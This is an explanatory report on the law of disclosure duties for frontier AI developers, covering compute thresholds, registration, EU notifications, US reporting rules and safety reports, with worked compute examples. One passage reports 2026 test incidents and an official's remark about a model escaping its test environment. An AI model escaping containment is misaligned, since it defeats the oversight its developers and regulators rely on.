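# Disclosure duties in regulatory filings for frontier AI models and training compute

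## What developers file, how a filing can be wrong and what the law can do about it

Disclosure duties for frontier AI legally require the companies that build the largest AI models to tell public authorities who they are, how much computing power they used and what their safety tests found. A frontier model here means a general-purpose AI model trained with more computing power than a legal threshold, which California and New York both set at 10^26 arithmetic operations. These duties already apply to developers in the European Union, China and California, and will extend to New York and Illinois at the start of 2027, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports.

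Developers write their own filings, and the authority usually has no other source to check them against. An error can therefore go unnoticed outside the company for a long time. The law has to specify what happens when someone discovers one, and whether a developer may omit an important fact that nobody thought to ask for.

### Why regulators rely on the developer's word

Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during its development and how it performed on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that they keep much of this information private. For training data, at least, they have some legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property and the security of the model.

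Regulators have the least information about models that a company uses only in-house. They can learn about a model on sale from user complaints, outside researchers, journalists and rivals, but they lack these sources when only employees use the model. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee these models but could compel companies to provide it only if that oversight already existed. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with drug makers, who must hand over trial protocols and results before and during testing. On their reading, California and New York get summaries of risk assessments without the underlying test data and have no independent way to verify them.

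New York's governor has since opened a research centre that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' safety frameworks, according to Infobae. However, these frameworks describe procedures, so reviewing them does not give the state raw test results.

### Registration, compute declarations and safety filings

Registration puts a developer or model on an official list. In New York, every large frontier developer (one whose group revenue passed $500 million in the previous year) must register by filing a disclosure statement. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the statement to give the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people. The state opened its portal for these filings on 10 November 2026.

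In a compute declaration, a developer tells an authority how much training compute, or what computing hardware, it has used or plans to use. In the European Union, for example, developers must notify the European Commission of any model whose training compute reaches 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

A safety filing covers risks, tests, safeguards or incidents, and the developer either publishes it or sends it to an authority. In a typical example, California's frontier AI statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The legislature explained in the opening section that the major developers had been publishing safety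 frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

### Training compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, again and again until the outputs improve. Every adjustment costs arithmetic. One multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of them. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out two ways to work out that total, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who wrote it, boil each down to one line. The first counts the arithmetic:

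compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition at each connection inside the model. The 3 reflects that working out the corrections takes about twice as much computation as producing the output, and training requires both. For a language model, the connections are roughly the parameters and the examples are tokens, which are fragments of words. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using each token once, would take 2 × 10^12 × 3 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 90% of the threshold in California and New York.

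The second method starts from the hardware:

compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. If 35,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP a second run for 100 days at 30% utilisation, the total is about 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the first result. At 40% utilisation, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. Sevilla and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for large language models but say they are unsure of the best figure. A developer can read its utilisation from its own logs, but an outsider has to guess, so an outside estimate will rarely settle whether a model near the threshold exceeds it. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, some estimates are based only on the training budget or the model's benchmark scores.

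Training rarely stops after the first run through the data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the parameters to favour what scored well. California's statute and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the law behind New York's registration duty, both count this stage and any later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold. An engineer who puts only the original data set into the first formula will leave out this additional compute. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises companies to keep a memorandum of the computing assumptions behind their legal classification, and such a memorandum might catch this omission.

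### Four defects, and when they matter

The most obvious defect in a filing is a false statement, such as a compute total that is too low. A half-truth is accurate but misleads because of what it leaves out, as when a developer lists the 39 safety tests its model passed and omits the fortieth, which it failed. A pure omission leaves out a fact without making anything else in the filing misleading. A filing can also be accurate when submitted and later become outdated.

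Legislatures treat outdated filings inconsistently. A New York developer must renew its registration whenever there is a material change to what it reported. This amounts to a duty to update, meaning an obligation to correct or supplement a filing when the facts change or an error comes to light. But under the same New York statute, and in California, a developer that learns more about a safety incident after reporting it "may" file an amended report.

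These defects matter little unless the fact is material, meaning that it could have changed a reasonable regulator's decision. Much of this vocabulary comes from securities law, where the test refers to a reasonable investor instead. A misspelt street name in a registration is false but immaterial. A compute total on the wrong side of the threshold is almost automatically material, because it determines whether the duties apply. The materiality of test results is harder to judge. If a regulator has no power to stop a release, the question is whether accurate results could have led it to demand more information, open an inquiry or warn somebody. California and New York both ban "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but neither state's list of definitions includes "material".

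### Half-truth and silence in *Macquarie v. Moab*

The leading American case on the line between a half-truth and a pure omission concerns fuel oil. A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation ran storage terminals for liquid commodities, including No. 6 fuel oil, which contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency capped the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5%, effective by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 oil was declining. Its share price fell 41%, and Moab Partners, an investment firm, sued.

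Item 303, a disclosure regulation of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires companies to report known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue or income. Rule 10b-5(b), an anti-fraud rule, prohibits untrue statements of material fact and leaving out material facts if the "statements made" mislead without them. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), Moab argued that silence on an Item 303 matter was enough to breach the anti-fraud rule. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions, because a judge has to find a statement before asking what would have made it complete. Congress wrote a wider rule in Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which creates liability when a company's registration statement leaves out a material fact that the law requires in it.

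Kaswell's *The Dog That Didn't Bark and the AI Program* quotes the opinion's example of the difference between a pure omission and a half-truth. A child who eats a whole cake and doesn't tell his parents has committed a pure omission. If he tells them only that he had dessert, he has told a half-truth.

Moab reasonably replied, with the federal government's backing, that investors know companies must report such trends and so will take silence to mean there are none. The court answered that this would ignore the words "statements made" in the rule and turn a ban on fraud into a general duty of disclosure. Its definition of a pure omission still leaves some room for Moab's argument. Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"* quotes that definition, which covers silence only if the circumstances give it no "particular meaning". An empty box on a form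 that asks for all serious test failures arguably means "none".

*Macquarie* covers only lawsuits by private investors under one anti-fraud rule, and the SEC can still enforce Item 303 itself. Its distinction between a duty to speak and a ban on misleading speech also applies to AI, and a legislature that wants both has to write both. An earlier article in the National Law Review summarised the first version of New York's RAISE Act as barring false or misleading "statements or omissions". The 2026 replacement bars only false or misleading statements. If a court read the new text as the justices read Rule 10b-5(b), the change would favour a developer that stays silent.

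### What the developer knew

A developer can file a wrong figure innocently, negligently, recklessly or intentionally. The error is innocent if the developer took reasonable care, negligent if a careful developer would have caught it, and reckless if the developer suspected that the figure was unreliable and filed it anyway. It is intentional if the developer knew the figure was false. In everyday speech, "honest mistake" covers both innocent and negligent errors, but the law often separates them.

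In New York, the first RAISE text covered only developers that "knowingly" misled. The 2026 text drops that word and instead excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. For false information in a registration, it sets a daily penalty without mentioning state of mind. These differences can decide a case. According to the syllabus reproduced by the Cleveland Law Library, the US Supreme Court ruled in June 2023 on the False Claims Act, a federal statute against false claims for government money. It held that the statute's test of knowledge depends on what the defendant actually knew and believed, not on what a reasonable person might have known. A merely careless developer that sincerely believed its total was correct would pass a test like that, but could well fail one that requires the statement to be reasonable.

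### Consequences, and the difference between notice and approval

The mildest remedies an authority can use are requiring a correction and imposing a fine. New York combines them by fining a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to correct false registration information. A hundred days would cost $100,000, very little for a company with revenue above $500 million. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first breach of the main RAISE duties and up to $3 million for later ones.

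Heavier consequences affect permissions, meaning any licence, permit, clearance or accepted registration without which an activity is unlawful. Suspension stops a permission temporarily, as California's motor vehicle department did with the permit of the driverless-car company Cruise in 2023. Revocation ends it from that point on. Avoidance treats a permission or contract as if it had never existed, so anything done in reliance on it retroactively loses its legal cover. Insurers have historically used avoidance against customers who left something out of their applications.

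A wrong filing can also expose a developer to lawsuits under laws other than the one that required it. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn that investors' lawyers will compare what a company told regulators with what it told the market. They cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, more than double the number in 2023.

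Most AI rules, however, require developers to file a notice but not to get approval. A false notice can bring a fine, but there is no approval to revoke. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary arrangement for showing new models to the government, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. By contrast, the American AI Security Act, a House bill of 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models, with information on their training and safety tests. Release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations, though a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension. Under such a law, a false compute figure or a missing test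 result could undermine a clearance. The bill's prospects are unclear. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees interest in frontier safety bills in both parties but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

New York's registration falls somewhere between notice and approval. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but the section does not assign any official to approve the statement. It also treats a missing statement and a false one as separate failings with the same daily penalty, which suggests that a false statement still counts as a filing.

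### A developer with two problems

Consider a developer that has made a mistake and is also keeping something to itself.

In Problem A, the developer mistakenly leaves a reinforcement-learning stage out of its compute total, and so reports 90% of the legal threshold when the true figure is 115%. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, it has reported 9 × 10^25 and omitted 2.5 × 10^25, more than a fifth of the real total. The same percentages can be used for a jurisdiction with a different threshold. In this example, the developer had sensible checks but they failed, so the error is innocent. The statement is still false, and it is material because it makes the model appear to fall outside the law. Where no form requires a compute figure, the same mistake leads the developer to conclude that the law does not cover it, so it never submits a registration or safety filing.

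In Problem B, the developer knows of an alarming test result but doesn't disclose it, and no form or question covers it. This is a pure omission as long as the developer has said nothing that the result would make misleading. If it had published a statement about how well the model did in testing, leaving out the result could make that statement a half-truth.

Under a duty to answer, the developer only has to answer the questions it gets, truthfully and completely, so it may withhold the result. A duty to volunteer would require it to disclose material facts unasked. Longer forms narrow the gap between the two duties but don't close it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a list of information that companies could disclose about models they use in-house, but concedes that developers might treat any such list as the most they need to disclose.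 Problem A becomes harder when someone at the company later finds the missing stage. Whether the developer must then submit the correct total, and how quickly, depends on whether the law contains a duty to update.

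## Declaring training compute in the European Union and the United States

Regulators in the European Union and the United States both chose training compute to determine when a developer must report. The European duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The American duty began with a 2023 executive order and ended in January 2025, when a new president revoked the order before the Commerce Department had finished the rule specifying the detailed requirements.

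### The 10^25 presumption

The AI Act, the EU's general regulation on artificial intelligence, has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. The chapter's heaviest duties fall on providers of models "with systemic risk", who must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models ("high-impact capabilities"), or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

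Capabilities are hard to measure, especially before training has finished, so the legislature added training compute as a proxy. *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This text includes amendments to the Act up to 27 July 2026, which did not change the threshold.

The Commission must adjust the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported, citing an internal note, that the Commission planned to review it that year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models looked likely to pass 10^25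 within months. A developer whose model is ten times over the threshold can leave a whole training stage out of its count and still classify the model correctly. Counting errors can change the classification only for models close to the threshold, and as the largest training runs grow, those models increasingly come from companies some way behind the leaders.

### Notifying the Commission

The duty to notify falls on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The duty applies wherever the company is based. Article 52 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 52*) gives the provider at most two weeks from when the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

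The second trigger will usually come first, because companies reserve the chips for a large training run well in advance. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the passage in the Act's preamble that makes this point. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission therefore expects a provider to estimate its total compute before it starts the main pre-training run, the long first run on a large body of data. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider should notify at once. Otherwise, it should closely track actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify if the total is going to cross the threshold.

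The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The European Commission takes this to mean, in particular, the compute figure in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. The Commission does not list test results. Providers submit the notification through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

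A provider that believes it is below 10^25 sends no notification. Article 52 does not provide for a declaration that a model is not covered, so the European Commission receives no figure to question. The provider should still have the figure internally. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the computational resources used, and must on request give it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. Some open-source providers are exempt, unless their model has systemic risk.

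The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Contesting the classification

A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can still argue that, exceptionally, the model does not present systemic risks. It has to submit the argument with its notification, and it bears the burden of proof. The European Commission wants evidence of the model's current or expected capabilities, such as benchmark scores or forecasts of them. It also strongly advises providers to include any other information that bears on capabilities, such as the number of parameters and the training techniques. Safeguards do not support the argument, because the Commission considers a dangerous model dangerous even when it is well protected. It treats safeguards as part of the provider's risk management.

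Submitting arguments to the Commission does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the day the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it tells the provider of its decision.

After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it becomes known that the decision rested on "substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information". The provider must then supply all relevant information, and the Commission may turn the acceptance into a rejection. The wording does not depend on fault, so an innocent error can undo the decision as well as a lie.

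The guidelines do not specify how far back the reversal applies. An ordinary rejection has retroactive effect, but when the Commission reverses an acceptance, the model then "becomes" one with systemic risk. That wording reads more like revocation than avoidance, since it suggests that the provider did not owe the extra duties while the acceptance stood. This reading would also benefit a provider that had obtained the acceptance by deception, and the Commission might well resist it in such a case.

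### Models the Commission was not told about

If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that it was not notified about, it may designate the model as such. It may also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold but has capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models that meet it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

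According to the European Commission, a provider designated because its model has equivalent capabilities must meet the extra duties from the day it is told of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. A provider that should have notified the Commission but did not has been subject to the duties since its model met the condition, and may also be fined. The public list of models with systemic risk, which the Commission publishes, can also be incomplete if a provider fails to notify the Commission.

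These powers only work if the Commission finds out that a declaration is missing or wrong. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) examined compute measurement for the Commission's research centre, and its summary in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes checking both declared and undeclared training runs as a challenge. International inspectors can compare a declaration of nuclear material with the material itself, but a finished training run leaves mainly the developer's own records. The Commission can demand information from providers, and it first used this power on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. However, it still needs a reason to suspect that a particular provider's total is wrong.

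### What counts towards the total

The preamble to the Act counts pre-training, the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by a model) and fine-tuning toward the cumulative total. Because training methods change quickly, the European Commission gives a general rule instead of a complete list. Under this rule, providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributed to updating its parameters.

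If a provider generates 100 private synthetic data samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to make the selection. If it builds a model by merging the parameters of earlier ones, it must also count the compute used to train those earlier models. Providers count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so using low-precision arithmetic does not reduce the total.

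They may leave out several other kinds of compute:

- safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses
- failed experiments that taught the engineers something but whose results they threw away
- synthetic data that is publicly available
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade answers in reinforcement learning
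- calculations repeated only to save memory.

Reinforcement learning updates the model's parameters, so its compute belongs in the total, but the compute used to train a separate reward model does not. The guidelines do not specify whether to count the compute the model uses to produce the attempts to be graded, though the general rule and the treatment of discarded samples both suggest counting it. An engineer could reasonably be unsure about some of these items, but hardly about whether to count reinforcement learning at all.

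The European Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the main pre-training run starts, even after release, as part of the same model's life, so a company cannot restart the count by giving the updated version a new name.

### Two estimates and a 30% margin

The guidelines describe the same two estimation methods as Sevilla and colleagues, one based on hardware use and the other on the model's architecture. For dense language models, the architecture method simplifies to C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

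The European Commission illustrates both methods with unnamed models. The architecture method gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. For another model, trained for 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. With the 30% utilisation that Sevilla and colleagues recommend for large language models, the estimate would be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, around 40% lower.

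A provider may use any method to estimate training compute as long as the result is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures are difficult to produce, for instance before training is complete. It expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

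Many companies take a finished model and train it further. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. A modifier that neither knows the original figure nor can estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold: about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. (The second figure comes from 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission generally starts to regard a model as general-purpose.)

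If the original model has systemic risk and the modification passes the one-third threshold, the law presumes that the new version also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must send its own notification. For ordinary general-purpose models, a modifier only has to document its changes and the data it added. In both cases, applying the threshold depends on the first developer's calculation of training compute.

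### The missing stage under EU law

Suppose that the developer in Problem A trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Its engineer applies the architecture formula:

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose an engineer calculates that a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is 90% of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the developer does not notify. But the engineer has left out a reinforcement-learning stage of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the true total of 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP is above the threshold.

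| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Lowest true value within 30% of the estimate | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Developer's estimate | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Threshold in the AI Act | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| True total | 1.15 × 10^25 |
| Highest true value within 30% of the estimate | 1.17 × 10^25 |

The error is about 28% of the estimate, just inside the margin. The developer has a defence on a literal reading of the guidelines, which refer to an "overall" margin and do not distinguish between sources of error. The guidelines also rely on the provider's best judgement, and this developer sincerely thought its figure was accurate.

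The defence is weak, mainly because the margin appears in the part of the guidelines on how to estimate compute. On what to estimate, the Commission wants any compute that directly updates the parameters to be included, and the engineer did not measure the reinforcement-learning stage at all. The Commission allows a margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, but the company ran this stage itself and could have looked up the figure.

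Leaving out the stage also uses up nearly all of the tolerance, so almost none is left for real uncertainty. If the engineer had underestimated the pre-training by 5% too, the true total would be 1.195 × 10^25, almost 33% above the estimate.

Even a generous reading would not take the model out of the class, because Article 51 depends on the computation actually used and contains no margin for error. The Commission could not add one through non-binding guidelines. A more careful developer could face the same difficulty. If it counts every stage and arrives at 9.0 × 10^24, but poor utilisation data make that figure 28% too low, its model has crossed the threshold even though it estimated properly. The guidelines do not settle what a provider should do when its range of uncertainty includes 10^25. Notifying would be the cautious course, since a provider can contest the classification at the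 same time.

In this example, the total exceeds the threshold whether or not the compute used to generate attempts for the grader counts. If the model produced 3.1 trillion tokens in reinforcement learning and then trained on all of them, it would use about 2 operations per parameter to produce each token and about 6 to train on it, giving the stage's 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Counting only the training part would reduce the stage to 1.9 × 10^24 operations and the total to 1.09 × 10^25.

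The hardware method could have exposed the mistake. On chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation, the stage would take 10,000 chips about a week. Work on that scale appears in the logs, though someone would have to separate it from evaluations and other jobs that do not count. The Commission does not require providers to compare the two methods, but a developer within 30% of the threshold has good reason to do so.

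When the developer discovers the error, it must notify without delay. The two-week limit has probably expired, because it also runs from the moment the model met the condition, whether or not anyone knew. The systemic-risk duties date from the same moment. An honest mistake therefore does not change the model's status, although the Commission could take it into account in deciding on a fine. The developer never filed a figure, so no separate duty to correct one is necessary. The position is less clear for a provider that notified 1.2 × 10^25 and later finds that the total was 1.5 × 10^25. Article 52 does not expressly require it to amend the notification, though it must keep its technical documentation up to date.

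The mistake can also mislead a company that modifies the model. If the modifier adds 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and relies on the original estimate, it will calculate the one-third threshold as 3.0 × 10^24 and conclude that it has passed it. A third of the true total is about 3.8 × 10^24, so the modifier would take on a provider's duties only because the first developer had miscounted.

In Problem B, the developer can leave the alarming test result out of an ordinary notification, which covers compute and method, though the Act's separate duties on safety reports may still cover it. If the developer contests its classification, however, it is arguing about the model's capabilities, and the test result is plainly relevant. If the Commission accepts the arguments without seeing the result, its decision rests on substantially incomplete information, so the developer has to disclose it. Article 52 contains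 no general duty to volunteer information, but a developer that asks for an exemption takes on something close to that duty.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting provisions relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over industry, including the power to collect information for national defence. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful "dual-use" models, meaning those that could pose serious risks to security or public safety.

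The companies had to report their training activities, who owned and held the models' parameters, how they secured both the training and the parameters, and the results of red-team tests. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that California and New York later adopted. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code.

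Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Article 52 has no equivalent duty. Officials can verify a cluster more easily than a completed training run because they can visit the building, and they can calculate what the cluster could train from its peak speed. At 30% utilisation, a cluster with a peak of exactly 10^20 operations a second would perform 10^26 operations in about 39 days.

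### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in September 2024 to make these reports routine. It would have required American companies and individuals to notify the bureau every quarter of any training run of more than 10^26 operations, and of any acquisition of a computing cluster with fast internal networking and a peak above 10^20 operations a second. The notices would have covered activity under way or planned for the next six months.

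After receiving the notice, the bureau would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. The questions could have covered the subjects in the executive order, along with other matters of safety, reliability and national security. The proposal also provided for follow-up questions and corrections. For a time, companies that had reported before would have had to file a statement of no activity when they had nothing new to report.

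The company had to announce the activity and then answer whatever questions the bureau chose to ask. The broad final category of questions let officials ask about almost any risk, but it did not require a company to raise one itself. This design had an advantage over a fixed form because officials could follow up on a vague reply or ask about a danger that nobody had foreseen when writing the rule. However, it also relied on officials to think of the right questions.

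Statements of no activity would have closed part of the gap that exists in Europe. A company that dropped below the threshold would have had to say so in writing, and a written statement can be false. The gap would have remained for a company that had never crossed the threshold, or believed it hadn't, because it would have sent nothing and received no questions.

The developer in Problem A believes that it used 9 × 10^25 operations, below the American threshold of 10^26, when it used 1.15 × 10^26. Its cluster might not have triggered a report either, because the 35,000 chips in the earlier calculation have a combined peak of 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second, about a third of the reporting level. The developer might also have argued that it had conducted two training runs, neither above 10^26. The proposed definition of training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which suggests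 that the bureau wanted to count later stages, but the words "training run" were less clear on this point than the AI Act's "cumulative amount". Criminal penalties under the Defense Production Act's information-gathering section require a wilful failure, so a developer that made an honest mistake would have had to file late but would not have committed that offence.

In Problem B, the developer could have kept the result to itself until the bureau asked. One of the bureau's first questions would probably have been about red-team results, and a truthful and complete answer would have had to include any result the question covered.

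President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule.

### False statements to federal officials

Section 1001 of Title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime to lie to the federal government about a matter within its jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. The section covers unsworn statements and information that a developer provides voluntarily, so it applies whether or not a reporting rule exists.

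The section covers false statements, false documents and concealing a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device", if the person acted knowingly and wilfully. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Gaudin* (1995) that a statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence, or is capable of influencing, the decision of the body that receives it.

The reference to concealment makes silence a crime only where some other rule creates a duty to speak, as a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Safavian* (2008). David Safavian, a senior official at the agency that manages federal property, asked its ethics officers whether he could go on a golf trip with the lobbyist Jack Abramoff. He didn't tell them that Abramoff was interested in properties the agency controlled. Prosecutors argued that once he had asked for advice, he had to disclose all the relevant facts. The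 court overturned his convictions for concealment because no statute or regulation had clearly required him to disclose those facts.

Section 1001 therefore strengthens a duty to answer without requiring developers to disclose anything more. The developer in Problem A commits no crime by giving officials a total that it believes, but it could commit one by repeating that total after someone has found the missing stage. The developer in Problem B can remain silent if nobody asks, but it makes a false statement if it tells officials that testing revealed nothing alarming.

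### Federal reporting in late 2026

Since the revocation, this general law has been the main federal law covering compute declarations. Under President Trump's voluntary arrangement of June 2026, a developer can decline to give its compute total, but if it takes part, Section 1001 applies to what it tells officials.

Besides the American AI Security Act, one other bill would make reporting compulsory again. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to give the Department of Energy details of the training on request. A developer that failed to comply could not lawfully deploy the model. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

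## Safety reports and information requests under the EU AI Act

Once a model counts as having systemic risk, the European Commission needs much more information about it than its training compute. The provider keeps most of the evidence, including the results of its own tests, until the Commission asks for it. Companies that signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook published on 10 July 2025, promise to send much of it without being asked. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the duties have applied since August 2025, but that the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

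### The provider's own file

Article 53 of the Act requires providers to keep technical documentation up to date and hand it over on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include the compute used, the model's architecture, its training methods and the origin of its data. For a model with systemic risk, the documentation must also describe in detail any red-teaming and how the provider evaluated the model, including the results, which the annex does not limit to favourable ones.

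Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the heavier duties that Article 55 places on providers of systemic-risk models. Of these, only the duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" requires the provider to send the AI Office anything unprompted. An engineer who finds an alarming test result must make sure that it is documented, but Article 55 does not require the provider to send that documentation to the AI Office.

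Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The rules for unreleased models are less clear. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) quotes a passage from the preamble that excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. However, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider can also place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk. A company therefore can't safely treat a systemic-risk model as unreleased if its staff use it in their daily work. A model still in testing may well fall outside the Act.

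The best-known incidents of 2026 happened during tests. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, specialists doubt that the Act covers them, but a Commission official argued that the Act can apply when a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Article 55 partly supports the official's view because it requires providers to assess risks arising from a model's development.

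### The Model Report

Companies that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter promise to write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk. They must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. A provider acting in good faith may send a shorter interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the provider can release the model without waiting for a reply.

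In the report, the provider explains why it considers the remaining systemic risks acceptable, what safety margin is left, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasoning. It also describes its risk analysis and safeguards, including their limits, and attaches any available reports from independent evaluators. For each relevant evaluation, it includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Officials can read these samples instead of relying on the provider's summary, and random selection makes it harder for the provider to show only reassuring results.

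The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The Code gives several examples:

- one of the conditions that the provider had listed in advance has come about
- the model's capabilities have changed materially, for instance through further training or access to new tools
- customers are using the model in materially different ways
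- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss
- new evidence suggests that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

If the provider itself changes the model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish the update before releasing the change. In other cases, it must update the report within a reasonable time of learning of the grounds for doing so, and then give the AI Office the new version within five business days. For its most capable models on the market, it also sends an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

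### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Code sets deadlines in days for "without undue delay", which the Act does not quantify. The deadline depends on the harm to which the model contributed.

| Type of incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
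| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. Until the incident is resolved, the provider updates its report at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

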